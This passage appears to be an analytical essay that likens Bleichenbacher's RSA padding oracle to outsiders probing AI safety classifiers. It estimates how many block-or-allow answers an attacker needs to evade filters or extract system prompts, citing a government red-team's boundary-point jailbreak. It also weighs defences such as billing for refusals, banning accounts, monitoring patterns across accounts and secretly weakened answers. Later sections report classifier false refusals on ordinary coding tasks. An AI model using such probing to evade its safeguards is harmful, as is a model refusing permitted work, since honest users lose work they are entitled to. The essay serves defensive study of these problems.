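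Their main theorem is that, for a language model that could produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can tell, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard is such an algorithm, because it gives the right verdict on every text. When a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of the exceptions.

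A ban on particular phrasings is decidable, as is the padding format, but a ban on programs that do something harmful when they run is undecidable. If a harmful action is added to the end of a program that only calculates, the new program does harm exactly when the calculation finishes. An algorithm that could always detect the harm could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Amer and colleagues prove similar results for two other policies. One forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic. The other forbids messages that would lead an idealized reader, who carries out any instructions exactly and never runs out of time, to a harmful act.

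The theorem implies little about how well a real filter works. A model with a maximum answer length can produce only finitely many texts, so an exact guard exists in principle, although no general method constructs it from the policy and the length limit. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for a guard in ordinary use. The false positives that Anthropic acknowledges may come from ordinary engineering limits, and better training might remove many of them.

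Amer and colleagues also point out that exact checks are sometimes possible elsewhere in a system. A monitor that sees every action a running program takes, and can stop each one, can enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions exactly. For example, a check that stops an AI agent from calling a payment tool resembles a padding check much more than a classifier for dangerous biology does.

A classifier's errors affect premise 3 less than one might expect. A block shows that the classifier's score for a request was over its threshold, even if the request was harmless. Someone who took every block as proof of harm would sometimes be wrong, but someone who wants to learn the filter's rule, including its mistakes, can still learn from every block.

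An outsider probing an AI filter has to learn the rule itself, which Bleichenbacher's attacker could read in a published standard. That attacker lacked only one number, which contained 46 random bytes of secret. Even the lightweight linear probe in Anthropic's two-stage system has a weight for every activation it reads, and the second-stage classifier is much larger. No list of four conditions, like the one that defines valid padding, would reproduce their decisions. The outsider therefore has to infer the rule from the filter's answers, and how much he can infer depends on how one answer bears on the next.

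### No multiplication for sentences

An attacker with an RSA ciphertext can ask the oracle about the hidden number multiplied by 44, and then by 101, and both answers constrain the same unknown. Håstad and Näslund's proof in *The Security of all RSA and Discrete Log Bits* relies on this ability and very little else about RSA. The "essential property" is that anyone who has the encryption of x can construct the encryption of ax for any known a. Given that property, an attacker can efficiently recover a whole message using a device that predicts the bit at any one fixed position of a decrypted message slightly better than a trivial guess.

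They also state the problem without mentioning encryption. A black box holds a hidden number x. It accepts a multiplier a and returns a guess at one particular bit of ax mod N, and the task is to find x. For some values of N, the method may find a factor of N instead of x. An ordinary RSA modulus has two prime factors, so finding one is just as useful to an attacker.

A filter has nothing that corresponds to the multiplier. Suppose a request scores 0.4 and the filter blocks at 0.5. If the user replaces a word with a synonym or translates the request into French, the new score might be 0.3 or 0.7, and no formula derives it from the old one. This is true even of the linear probe. It adds up weighted activations, so doubling every activation would double the sum, but users supply words, and the language model that turns words into activations is not linear.

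Without a rule of this kind, an answer proves something about only one request. In the small RSA example, a single acceptance eliminated 98 of 100 possible messages. But suppose an outsider has a list of 1,000 similar requests, sends one and sees it blocked. The block logically rules out none of the 2^999 possible patterns of verdicts for the other 999.

In practice, though, the outsider can infer much more than the verdicts logically imply, because the classifier has to generalize. Its developers trained it on a limited number of examples and expect it to judge requests it has never seen, which is possible only if similar requests tend to get similar scores. If an outsider could learn nothing from one verdict about the next, the filter would also be useless to the company that runs it.

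This regularity supports estimates and not deductions. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a filter blocks her customers' harmless questions about yeast. She picks 400 of them at random and the filter blocks 40. Her estimate is 10%, and the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points in either direction. With 1,600 questions she could halve the margin. But she would still not know for certain what the filter would do with a question she had not sent, and if her customers began to ask about mold, the estimate might no longer apply. The rule-matching rates that Yao and colleagues reported for their copies of commercial guardrails are statistical in the same way.

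Such an estimate may be all that someone needs, but it never narrows the candidates to one, whereas Bleichenbacher's attack did.

### What noise costs the outsider

A language model often gives different answers to the same request, because the software picks each token partly at random. A filter that reads the answers may block one and pass another. The models' own refusals vary too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, refused only half of the requests in which Serpa and colleagues included a piece of the secret code. By contrast, a TLS server's format check always gave the same result for the same block, even when network delays made that result hard to observe.

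Random errors look like a protection, and information theory gives a measure of how much they protect. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If chance flips a share f of the answers, each one carries

I = 1 + f log2(f) + (1 − f) log2(1 − f)

bits. The table shows what that does to the number of questions.

| Share of answers flipped | Bits per answer | Answers that replace one reliable answer, at best | Repeats for a majority vote that is right 99% of the time |
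|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 | 31 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The third column gives the theoretical limit for a long series of questions, which an outsider can approach by choosing questions whose answers check one another. The last column describes the cruder method of repeating the same question and taking the majority answer. With either method, noise increases the number of questions the outsider needs, but it does not stop the leak unless the answers are as random as coin tosses. Random delays failed to protect TLS servers for the same reason.

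Cryptographers had settled this point for RSA ten years before Bleichenbacher's paper. During the 1980s they studied how accurately a device must predict the last bit of a decrypted message before someone could use it to recover the whole message. The first proof required a device that was almost always right. Later proofs lowered the required accuracy to just over 75%, then to about 73%. *RSA and Rabin Functions* (Alexi, Chor and colleagues, 1988) showed that any accuracy noticeably better than 50% is enough.

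The earlier methods had stalled because they compared the device's answers about pairs of related numbers, and an error in either answer spoiled the comparison. Alexi and colleagues generated the pairs so that they already knew one answer in each pair with high probability. They needed the device only for the other answer, and a majority vote over many pairs removed the remaining errors. Their result shows that noise alone does not protect a secret, but the method cannot be used to query a filter because every step depends on multiplying ciphertexts.

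A majority vote also removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a classifier blocks a harmless question because of the word "culture", it will probably block it on the 31st attempt too. This doesn't hinder someone learning the filter's rule, because a consistent mistake is part of the rule, but it can mislead someone looking for a password. If a guard blocks every answer that contains a long string of digits, whether or not the string is part of the password, repetition will make the outsider more confident that an unrelated string belongs to the password.

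The table assumes balanced questions, but the questions in a real attack can be extremely unbalanced. By Bleichenbacher's figures, a random block passes the padding check about once in 364,000 attempts. An acceptance provides about 18.5 bits, but it is so rare that the average blind query provides only about 0.000055 bit. A balanced question to a filter that errs 30% of the time would provide about 2,000 times as much. In the last phase of the attack, when the attacker can target his queries, the server accepts about one block in 11 by the same figures, and each answer provides about 0.44 bit on average.

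Noise removes a larger share of the information from unbalanced questions than from balanced ones. If noise had randomly flipped 10% of the server's answers, false acceptances would have outnumbered real ones by about 40,000 to one. The information in a blind query would have fallen by a factor of about eight, compared with less than two for a balanced question. With 30% of the answers flipped, the factor for a blind query would have been about 40.

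Guesses at a password are usually unbalanced too. If the three-character piece in a request to DeepSeek were equally likely to be in the code or not, the refusal rates that Serpa and colleagues measured would give about 0.31 bit per answer. But a 16-character code contains at most 14 of the 238,328 possible pieces, so a random piece would be in it about once in 17,000 attempts, and an answer would give about 0.0004 bit on average. That assumes the model never refuses when the piece is absent. If it did so 1% of the time, a rate too low to rule out with 20 test requests, almost all the refusals would be false alarms. Noise therefore protects a password better than it appears from the table, at least until the outsider can ask balanced questions.

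### When the system returns text

The TLS server revealed almost nothing to the attacker except whether a block had passed. A language model returns text, and one word chosen from 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, compared with at most 2.8 bits for Anthropic's refusal fields.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a measure that covers everything the user sees. Let Z be the observable response, which might include the answer, the model's visible reasoning or the probability it gave to each token. Let T be whatever the outsider wants to know. The leak per query is the mutual information I(Z;T), the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the uncertainty about T. If T is a stored secret with K equally likely values, and the outsider accepts a probability ε of getting it wrong, he needs at least

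N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2(K) − 1) / I(Z;T)

queries. The formula follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the chance of error with the amount of information received.

For a random 16-character code of letters and digits, K is 62^16 and log2(K) is about 95. With ε at 1%, the outsider needs at least 94 reliable yes-or-no answers, or at least 787 if noise flips 30% of them at random. These are lower bounds, and with the unbalanced guesses described above he would need far more answers.

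Kaneko and Baldwin also present a simpler bound, log2(1/ε)/I(Z;T), as general, but it fails in some cases. If the secret is the result of one coin toss and the system truthfully reveals it, one query is enough to learn it with no chance of error, yet the simpler bound gives a minimum of seven queries for an error rate of 1%. The version with K does not have this fault.

They tested the relationship on seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a small version of GPT-4o. The tasks included recovering system prompts, recovering text that a model had been trained to forget, and obtaining output that a safety classifier would flag. For each setting, they estimated the leak per query and counted the queries that an adaptive method needed. On logarithmic scales, the results for every model lay close to a line with a slope of −1, so doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries. Success took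 about a thousand queries when only the answers were visible, about a hundred when the token probabilities were visible too, and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible. Adapting queries to earlier answers was as important as it was in Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack. Methods that ignored earlier answers needed far more queries and did not follow the line.

The results fit the theory best when the outsider is looking for something that existed before the first question, such as a system prompt. Even then, Kaneko and Baldwin counted a prompt as recovered when its textual similarity reached 0.8, so a success was not necessarily an exact copy. For flagged output, T is only whether the latest response counts as a success. There is no hidden value for the answers to narrow down, so the theorem about stored secrets does not explain the observed slope of −1.

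The experiments also suggest that randomness does not always hide information. When Kaneko and Baldwin made the models' choice of words less random, each query leaked less and the attacks took more queries. A flipped answer destroys information, but a model that varies its wording may show more of what it could say, so its noise is not simply a version of the noise in the table.

All of this assumes that the outsider wants to learn a secret or get past a filter. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, argue that he may need to do neither, because permitted answers can themselves convey harmful information. Ordinary confidential data can leak in the same way. Suppose a company refuses to disclose its director's salary, but will say that its ten employees earn $900,000 in total and that the other nine earn $700,000 between them. Together, these two permitted answers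 show that the director earns $200,000.

Glukhov and colleagues separate two kinds of adversary. A "security" adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden text, and an output filter can in principle catch that text. An "inferential" adversary wants to know something, and he makes progress whenever an answer raises his confidence in the right conclusion. They measure the leak as

p_after × log2(p_after / p_before)

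where the two probabilities are his confidence in the correct answer before and after the conversation. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.03 bit, because the adversary still does not believe the answer. In their tests, smaller models gained information about hazardous subjects from larger models' permitted answers, even with filters in place. The questions came from a multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge, and experts did not consider its contents explicitly dangerous, so the tests show that information gets through without showing how much harm it could do.

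Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if a filter limits the leak from any one interaction to ε, the total from k separate interactions is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the answers. According to them, the extra term can vanish when there is a single true value and every answer is a deterministic function of it. The limits then add, so a thousand interactions that leak at most 0.01 bit each can leak at most 10 bits in total. Bleichenbacher's server has this structure, with one hidden number and one fixed test, but ordinary text may not. The payroll total and the nine salaries reveal almost nothing about the director's salary separately, but together they reveal it completely, so a limit on each answer would not by itself limit the total leak.

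No company is known to run a filter with a proven limit of this kind. Glukhov and colleagues show that such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn, if what they want to know is closely tied to what the provider wants to withhold.

If they are right, the block-or-pass signal is probably a minor leak of harmful knowledge. A provider could make every refusal look like an ordinary answer and still reveal more through the answers it permits. The designers of TLS did not have this problem, because the server never sent decrypted data to a stranger and the result of the format check was the main thing left to hide. An AI system is more like TLS when a guard withholds any answer containing a password, because the block may then be the most informative thing the user sees.

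### How far the answers add up

For RSA, premise 3 holds exactly, because every acceptance gives an inequality about the same number.

For a short stored secret, the premise nearly holds. The secret has one value, and each reliable answer about it rules out some of the alternatives. The outsider cannot calculate how a guard will react to a guess that is almost right, and he has to allow for refusals that have other causes. But he can correct for mistakes at the end, because he can test a password by trying it on the account. Debenedetti and colleagues' experiment with private keys fits this category, since they recovered most of the keys but not all.

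An outsider can only make a statistical estimate of a safety classifier's rule from its answers. More answers improve the estimate for the kinds of request he has sampled, but it may fail for new kinds, and no final test can confirm that he has found the rule.

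## Hiding the signal, pricing it or watching for abuse

The argument's last premise is that an outsider can ask enough questions. AI providers have more control over this than web server operators had in 1998, because they usually deal with account holders instead of anonymous strangers.

### How many questions are enough

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an attack using only block-or-allow answers defeated Anthropic's safety classifiers after about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's after about 800,000.

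Bleichenbacher needed between 300,000 and 2 million questions in his own tests. The counts are similar only by coincidence, because the RSA figure depends on the key length and the chance that a random block passes the format check, and a classifier has no equivalent of either. The goals also differed, since the institute was trying to get past the filters, not recover a hidden message. Still, in both cases a yes-or-no signal was enough, and a determined attacker could ask as many questions as the attack required.

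Unlike ordinary customers, UK AISI's researchers had accounts that were exempt from bans. The institute notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Both companies have since added countermeasures. Premise 4 therefore holds for a skilled team whose accounts stay open, but the result does not show whether it holds for a customer whose account the provider can close.

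### Why TLS could make failures look alike

The proposal was for AI providers to copy TLS and make failures look alike. In TLS this barely affected honest users, because their browsers rarely failed the padding check. The attacker's handshake failed whether or not the padding was valid, so the server only had to make those two failures look the same.

To hide the signal, an AI provider would have to make a blocked request look like one that passed the filter, but a request that passes gets an answer, and no error message resembles an answer. The provider could report classifier refusals the same way as overloads and lost connections, but this would mostly confuse honest users. Someone could still tell a refusal from an overload by repeating the request, because a refusal would usually recur and an overload usually would not.

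Honest users of AI systems also fail the check much more often than honest browsers do. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a company sending a million requests a day would get about 500 refusals. The rate is far higher for some kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with and without certain safeguards. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished those tasks. Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%. If Anthropic had hidden the switches, outside testers would have seen a somewhat weaker model without knowing why.

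Users can act on a refusal if they know the reason for it. A biologist who knows that a classifier blocked her request can try another model, apply for special access or report a mistake. Such reports also help the provider. OpenAI, for instance, asks users of its programming tool Codex to report cases where it has wrongly sent their work to a weaker model.

### Answers made worse without notice

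To make a refusal look like a success, a provider has to return something that looks like an answer. Implicit rejection does this in RSA by returning a substitute message, which honest senders don't normally trigger. The AI equivalent is a false or deliberately weakened answer, and honest users would receive one whenever the classifier wrongly flagged their request.

Anthropic tried weakened answers in Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. The model had visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and invisible ones for requests to help build frontier language models. According to the original description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the invisible safeguards limited the model's effectiveness through methods such as changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations or making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic expected them to affect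 about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Complaints began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Many critics felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Some also objected to the restriction itself, particularly because Anthropic could still use the model for research that it was hindering elsewhere. The reaction therefore doesn't show how people feel about secrecy alone.

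By the next day Anthropic had agreed to make the safeguards visible, and flagged requests would fall back openly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. Anthropic said invisible safeguards could be aimed more narrowly and produced very few false positives, but it called its choice to hide them "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

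This is a serious argument for hiding the signal, because visibility could also hurt honest users. If outsiders can see every block, a provider may need a broader filter to withstand their probing, and that filter would block more harmless requests. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A weakened answer could also waste the time of a would-be attacker who knows too little to recognize it, but an honest beginner could not recognize it either and might act on it.

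Secret safeguards also make people doubt unaltered answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and a safeguard weakens another 0.03%. About 97% of the poor answers then have nothing to do with the safeguard, but a user who has heard of it can't tell which ones. She can't usefully report false positives, so the provider loses a way of finding them.

An outsider studying the filter can repeatedly ask questions whose answers he already knows and compare the average quality. A weakened answer is a noisier signal than a labeled refusal, so he needs more questions, and the number still grows with (σ/δ)², as it did for response times. Side effects can also reveal the weakening. Early prototypes of Anthropic's invisible safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, which produced apparent distress in the model. Anthropic tracked the problem and reports that the released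 version did not increase this apparent distress.

OpenAI had already faced complaints about an unannounced change of model. In February 2026 a Codex user wrote in the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026) that the tool had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The lack of notice made an ordinary customer look for the cause, but it did not hide the switch from someone willing to read the logs. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out. These are individual complaints and do not show how often OpenAI misjudged its customers. OpenAI planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on single requests.

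### Masking a refused answer under encryption

Hiding the signal makes more sense when the leak would expose the refused answer itself. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. RSA's malleability is a limited form of the same ability, because anyone can multiply an encrypted number without decrypting it. With schemes that support both addition and multiplication, a server can run a language model on an encrypted request and produce an encrypted answer.

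The server then can't see the request or the answer, so an ordinary filter has nothing to read. Min and colleagues run the filter on the encrypted data as well. It produces an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 if the filter accepts the request and close to 0 if it rejects it. For each token of the response, the server computes

Z = gY + (1 − g)R + (1 − g)ξ

where Y is the model's token, R is the corresponding token of a standard refusal and ξ is random noise. Only the user can decrypt Z. If g were exactly 0 for a rejected request, Y would disappear and the user would get the refusal. But this kind of encryption can only approximate a comparison with a threshold, so a little of Y can remain.

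In the paper's example, the vocabulary has four tokens, and each token is a list with a 1 in its own position. The model's token is (1, 0, 0, 0), the refusal token is (0, 0, 0, 1) and g is 0.01. Without noise, the user decrypts

(0.01, 0, 0, 0.99)

and the software picks the largest number, which gives the refusal. The 0.01 in the first position still reveals the token that the filter suppressed. With noise, the user instead gets about

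(0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94)

The software still picks the refusal, but the second-largest number is now in the third position, which is the wrong token. For an accepted request, 1 − g is close to 0, so the noise almost vanishes and leaves the answer intact.

The server draws new noise for every output, so a user might be able to average it out by repeating a request, as with the random delays in TLS. The noise therefore has to be large enough, compared with what remains of the answer, to withstand repetition. The worked example shows only that the noise can hide a token in a single output.

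Min and colleagues tested three existing filters on a small Llama model. The encrypted versions made the same decision as the originals in 99.7% of cases, so they also had the originals' weaknesses. One filter reduced the average success rate of attacks from 11.0% to 7.1%, but it rejected 1.83% of harmless requests. The other two rejected at most 0.17% of harmless requests but left the attack success rate almost unchanged, at 11.0% and 10.8%.

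HE-Guardrail hides the filter's refusals from the provider but not from the user, who reads them after decryption. The provider therefore can't charge for refusals or notice when a customer gets thousands of them.

### Charging for refusals and closing accounts

Anthropic charges for some refusals "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". If a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic bills for it when the category is biology, frontier model development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. It does not bill for these early refusals when the category is cybersecurity or general harms, or when no category is named. If the classifier stops the model partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the partial output in every category.

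Such a charge is fair only if the filter rarely blocks honest customers. If it blocks 0.05% of an honest customer's requests and 10% of those from someone probing it, the prober pays for 200 times as many refusals per request sent. If it also blocked 10% of the honest customer's requests, both would pay the same amount per request. That could easily happen to a laboratory working close to a prohibited subject, even if false positives are rare overall.

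The charge is unlikely to deter a well-funded attacker. UK AISI put the cost of its queries at about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's, a small fraction of a cent per query. At ten times the price, the Anthropic queries would have cost about $3,300, probably much less than the researchers' salaries.

Rate limits slow the attacker down. Every refused request counts against Anthropic's limits, even if the company does not bill for it. At a hundred requests a minute, 660,000 requests take about four and a half days, and at ten a minute they take more than six weeks. Honest customers with a lot of work face the same limits, so the provider can't set them very low for everyone.

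Banning an account stops its queries. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they don't show how many banned users had been probing a filter. They also don't show what share of bans were mistaken, since only about 3.5% of all bans were appealed. But they show that Anthropic can close accounts on a large scale, which an SSL server with anonymous clients could not do.

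### Watching many requests together

Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. UK AISI recommends it because defenses that consider one interaction at a time have trouble stopping an attack that combines information from many, and improving the classifier may not be enough.

Counting an account's refusals can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. Suppose a typical customer has one in 2,000 requests refused, while another account has ten refused out of 1,000. If each of that account's requests had the typical chance of refusal, independently of the others, the probability of ten or more refusals would be less than one in a billion. The provider can investigate the account without knowing which refusal, if any, concerned a harmful request.

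The real calculation is harder because refusals are concentrated among certain customers. Anthropic expected its invisible safeguards to affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and a company that builds language models would presumably account for far more of those cases than a bakery because of its line of work. A monitor therefore has to check more than the number of refusals, such as whether requests vary systematically or come from accounts that appear to be linked. Otherwise it will produce false positives of its own, and a customer can lose the whole account instead of one answer.

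A provider can monitor for abuse without hiding anything. An honest user still learns why her request failed, but someone who needs hundreds of thousands of answers has to collect them without being noticed, so monitoring directly addresses premise 4. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Investigators can therefore catch some organized misuse, but the number of operations they missed is unknown.

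An attacker can divide the work among many accounts so that none of them looks unusual. To detect this, the provider has to connect the accounts, which requires keeping data about them. This conflicts with zero data retention, under which a provider discards a business customer's requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then immediately deleting it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts.

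Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. The policy took effect on June 9, 2026, for organizations that had previously had zero retention. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. In a risk report quoted by The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Many businesses found it hard to accept, especially in regulated industries.

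A month of records should be enough to expose an attack from one account. Even if an attacker spread 660,000 requests evenly over a year, about 54,000 would fall in any 30-day period. Linking many accounts that each send only a few requests is harder.

Both companies have since proposed ways to look for patterns without reading customers' data. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, designed to detect risks such as repeated probing and coordination between accounts. The content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems examine it and send OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of activity, which the company can use to decide whether to act. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*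 (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the records in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of recent traffic and send any warnings to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to review them. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

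A warning sent to the customer is useful if a thief has stolen an employee's credentials, since the customer wants to stop the thief, but much less useful if the customer is probing the filter. OpenAI's design, unlike the other, also alerts the provider, which can then restrict the account. Neither announcement explains how well the system would link accounts belonging to different customers, each with its own storage and keys.

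### A stronger filter

A provider can also make each answer less useful to an attacker by improving the classifier. The refusal stays visible, but finding a weakness takes more attempts. Anthropic's main published effort to do this is Constitutional Classifiers++, a two-stage system of a probe and a larger classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their final system with three other designs. The first, an older system, used separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second used one classifier that read both together, and the third put a smaller classifier in front of that one. The final system replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

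| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues to 0.05%. Compared with the older system in the paper's table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The saving in compute is therefore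 much clearer than the benefit to users with harmless requests.

The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final system. They found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. If weaknesses were as frequent as in the older system, testers would have expected to find 3.7, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. UK AISI also used more than three times as many queries against Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

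Better accuracy would make the other remedies easier to use. With fewer false positives, a provider can charge for more categories of refusal without penalizing honest customers, and an unusual number of refusals becomes stronger evidence of probing. But a classifier with few false positives can still be a poor one, like the two permissive filters in HE-Guardrail.

### Leaving the knowledge out

TLS 1.3 solved the padding problem by removing RSA key exchange, and RFC 10015 later banned it in TLS 1.2 too. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. If a model could not help with cyberattacks, its provider would not need a filter for them, and attackers would have no refusals to study.

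A developer could try to build such a model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This would probably weaken the model's skill at cyberattacks without eliminating it, since finding flaws in code takes many of the same abilities as writing or repairing code.

That overlap also means that removing hacking knowledge from a model would probably make it less useful to defenders, who need to find flaws in computer systems before attackers do. A filter can make exceptions for approved users, but removing the knowledge takes it away from everyone. TLS could drop RSA key exchange without a similar loss because Diffie-Hellman could replace it.

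Removing knowledge from a model has an advantage when anyone can download the weights, because the knowledge stays missing unless the user has the data and computing power to train it back in. Someone running the model on his own computers can switch off any separate filter, and the developer cannot bill him, ban him or monitor his requests.
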